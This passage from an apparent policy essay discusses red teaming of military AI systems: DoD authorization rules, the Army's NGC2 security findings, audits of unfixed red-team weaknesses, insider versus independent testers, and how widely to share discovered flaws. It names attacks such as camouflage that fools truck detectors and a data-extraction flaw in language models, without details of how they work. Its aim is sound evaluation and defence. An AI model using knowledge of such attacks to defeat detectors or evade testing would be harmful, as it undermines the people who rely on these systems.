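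The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) gives officials similar choices. If a team can't fix a serious finding before deployment, the authorizing official can reject the system or approve it with a written justification that describes the remaining risk. The official can also authorize a system with conditions if its evidence has gaps.

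However, the guide's procedure for fixing and retesting suits software better than models. It begins with automated scans of the software and computers that support the model. After a repair, the team retests the model to check whether the repair has harmed its performance, not whether a disguise still fools it. The guide also says that authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance, though performance should inform their decisions. An official could follow the procedure and approve a drone with secure computers but a detector that dummy trucks easily fool.

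### The search for a documented fix

There appears to be no published military case in which a red team fooled a model in a fielded system, engineers changed the model, and the red team tried again with new attacks. The Dutch laboratory TNO retrained a detector and retested it on real camouflage, but no opponent adapted to the new version.

The closest case is NGC2, the Army's new command software, whose flaws were in ordinary security. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, signed a memo in September 2025 that found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls". The Army's chief information officer said the service had worked with the developer to rank and reduce the risks, Collins (2025) reported for the trade outlet Executive Gov.

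Testing continued after the repairs. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes a series of exercises in which soldiers stress-tested NGC2 while companies improved it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command assessed the system's defenses over the past year and passed its findings to the developers. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically isolated it, but the officer who described the test did not say whether anyone had compromised the application.

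The Army has published a finding, a statement that it reduced the risks, and evidence of further testing, but no list of the flaws with a retest result for each, so outsiders can't tell which repairs worked.

Past experience supports having that list. In 2012 the Pentagon's inspector general found that military organizations were failing to fix weaknesses that cyber red teams had reported. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that they still weren't fixing them consistently. Some organizations had never assessed how a weakness affected their mission, or had not sent the red team's report to the people who needed it. Nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for making sure weaknesses were fixed. US Southern Command provided evidence of work on 19 of 41 weaknesses.

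The audit is more than six years old, and practice may have improved. It still weakens the case for simply copying cyber red teaming. Sinha and colleagues count a strong reporting culture among cyber red teaming's advantages, but the military had accredited red teams and formal follow-up rules, and its organizations still left known vulnerabilities unfixed.

### Testing more than the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticize AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the software, people and organizations around them. They write mainly about generative AI. They trace red teaming back to Prussian war games and think it should question a plan's assumptions as well as attack the finished product. They propose that red teaming start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and continue until the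 system is retired.

For the truck-spotting drone, such a team would still look for patterns that hide a truck. It would also ask what the company does when the video cuts out, and whether operators keep checking alerts after 50 false ones.

Soldiers' experience with NGC2 supports the criticism. The system combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios reports that an earlier version made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pushed the vendors to redesign the login. During the 2026 experiment at Fort Irwin, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups. Laboratory tests of a model would not have revealed these problems, but they were not caused by an enemy, and ordinary user trials could have found them.

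Majumdar and colleagues therefore recommend making red teaming one part of a wider testing program. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) suggest using red teams to discover failures and field tests to show how often those failures occur in regular use. This works well for problems such as a clumsy login, but it is misleading for deliberate attacks because the enemy decides how often to use them. A field test of an attack also needs someone to carry it out.

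Wider testing can't replace narrow testing, either. A failure that occurs in one run out of 1,000 has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing in 50 field trials, while a laboratory can check a huge number of images. Defining red teaming so broadly also carries a risk, because a program could review its legal position, data policy and plan for retiring the system, and call that red teaming although nobody had attacked anything.

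The paper presents no experiment and acknowledges that cybersecurity practices may not transfer well to AI. Records of real failures would better show how much the criticism matters. Investigators could take 100 serious failures of AI systems from a year of exercises and count how many a test of the model alone would have caught. If the count were 80, the critics would be exaggerating, but if it were 20, spending most of a program's testing budget on the model would be a mistake.

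### Independence and access

A red team inside a program can get the model's parameters, its training data and the engineers' time. But it also has reasons to soften its findings, since the program manager may control its budget and its members' careers. Outsiders have less to lose from a harsh report but may spend weeks learning what an insider already knows.

The Federation of American Scientists memo favors testers with inside access. It argues that outside vendors are unlikely to fully replicate the Pentagon's knowledge of its missions, its classified descriptions of enemy threats and the unusual situations its systems face. It therefore proposes giving the red teaming to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, part of the CDAO. This would move testing away from vendors but place it in an office whose success depends on getting AI into use.

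Kennedy and colleagues favor independent testers, noting that many professionals support large-scale testing by third parties but few have tried to put it into practice. The NGC2 memo gives their position a little support. Anduril, the lead developer, had boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract, but a reviewer from the Army's information office rated the system "very high risk", BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. Nobody has published what the developer's own testers had found by then, so the case doesn't prove that they were lenient.

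A program could combine the two approaches by supplying the parameters and the engineers while a separate team picks the attacks and reports to someone with no stake in the delivery date. Army Cyber Command's work on NGC2 seems close to this. The Pentagon's operational test office could play the same role for major weapons, although it has lost more than half its staff. The rules of engagement need particular care, because a program that sets the scope alone can exclude the weakest part of its system.

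To measure the trade-off, an evaluator could secretly plant 20 weaknesses in copies of a system and give one copy to each team. Suppose the inside team finds 16, according to its logs, but reports only ten, while the outside team finds nine and reports them all. In that case the insiders had better access but wrote a softer report, so the best remedy would be to give the outsiders more access. If the insiders reported all 16, there would be little reason to worry that insiders in that program were too gentle. The evaluator would need clear rules for matching reports to planted flaws, given how the judging went in the Pentagon's bias bounty.

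### Secrecy and learning

Publishing a weakness can help an enemy exploit it, but hiding it prevents other programs from checking whether they have it too. In a civilian example from Sinha and colleagues, researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which better coordination might have prevented.

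Cybersecurity specialists usually handle the conflict by telling the system's owner first and publishing after a grace period. This assumes a fix will arrive. If a weakness can't be fixed, publishing it shows the enemy how to attack and does very little for the owner. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays and coordination among more people, but they don't specify when an unfixable weakness should become public.

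Armed forces can share findings inside a classified system rather than publish them or withhold them entirely. Majumdar and colleagues describe civilian centers that would send each report to the organizations that subscribe to a relevant tag, such as the name of a model. A military version could tag reports by model, sensor and training data, so that a team working on a ground vehicle would learn of a weakness in a drone that uses the same detector. The Department of Defense already encourages programs to share their security evidence, mainly to avoid repeating tests. In 2020 its Office of Inspector General recommended that one organization review red-team reports for weaknesses that affect many systems.

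How much a publication helps an enemy depends on how detailed it is. Defense One reported that Chinese companies already sell camouflage as a counter to AI. China's military would therefore learn little from a general statement that camouflage can fool detectors, but it would learn a lot from the exact pattern that defeats a particular American drone. The U.S. military could publish the general weakness and keep the pattern secret.

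Secrecy sometimes covers more than it needs to. The public summary of the 2020 audit says that military organizations fixed some weaknesses, partly fixed others and left the rest, but it does not give the number in each group. Those totals would have been little use to a hacker but would have shown Congress and the public how well the follow-up was working.

Secrecy about a weakness also loses value over time, and every program that wasn't warned stays exposed in the meantime. If an enemy has a 30 percent chance each year of discovering the weakness independently, it has about a 66 percent chance of discovering it within three years.

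Two measurements would help the military decide how widely to share the weaknesses that red teams find. The first is how often different programs have the same weakness. Testers could measure this by running one program's attacks against the others' models on a classified network. Bayer and colleagues' patches also worked on other detectors in the same family, which suggests that similar models could share many weaknesses. The second is how quickly enemies find weaknesses without help, which intelligence agencies might estimate from captured equipment. It would make sense to share common weaknesses widely if enemies find them quickly, and to keep quiet about a weakness that affects one system and is hard to discover.
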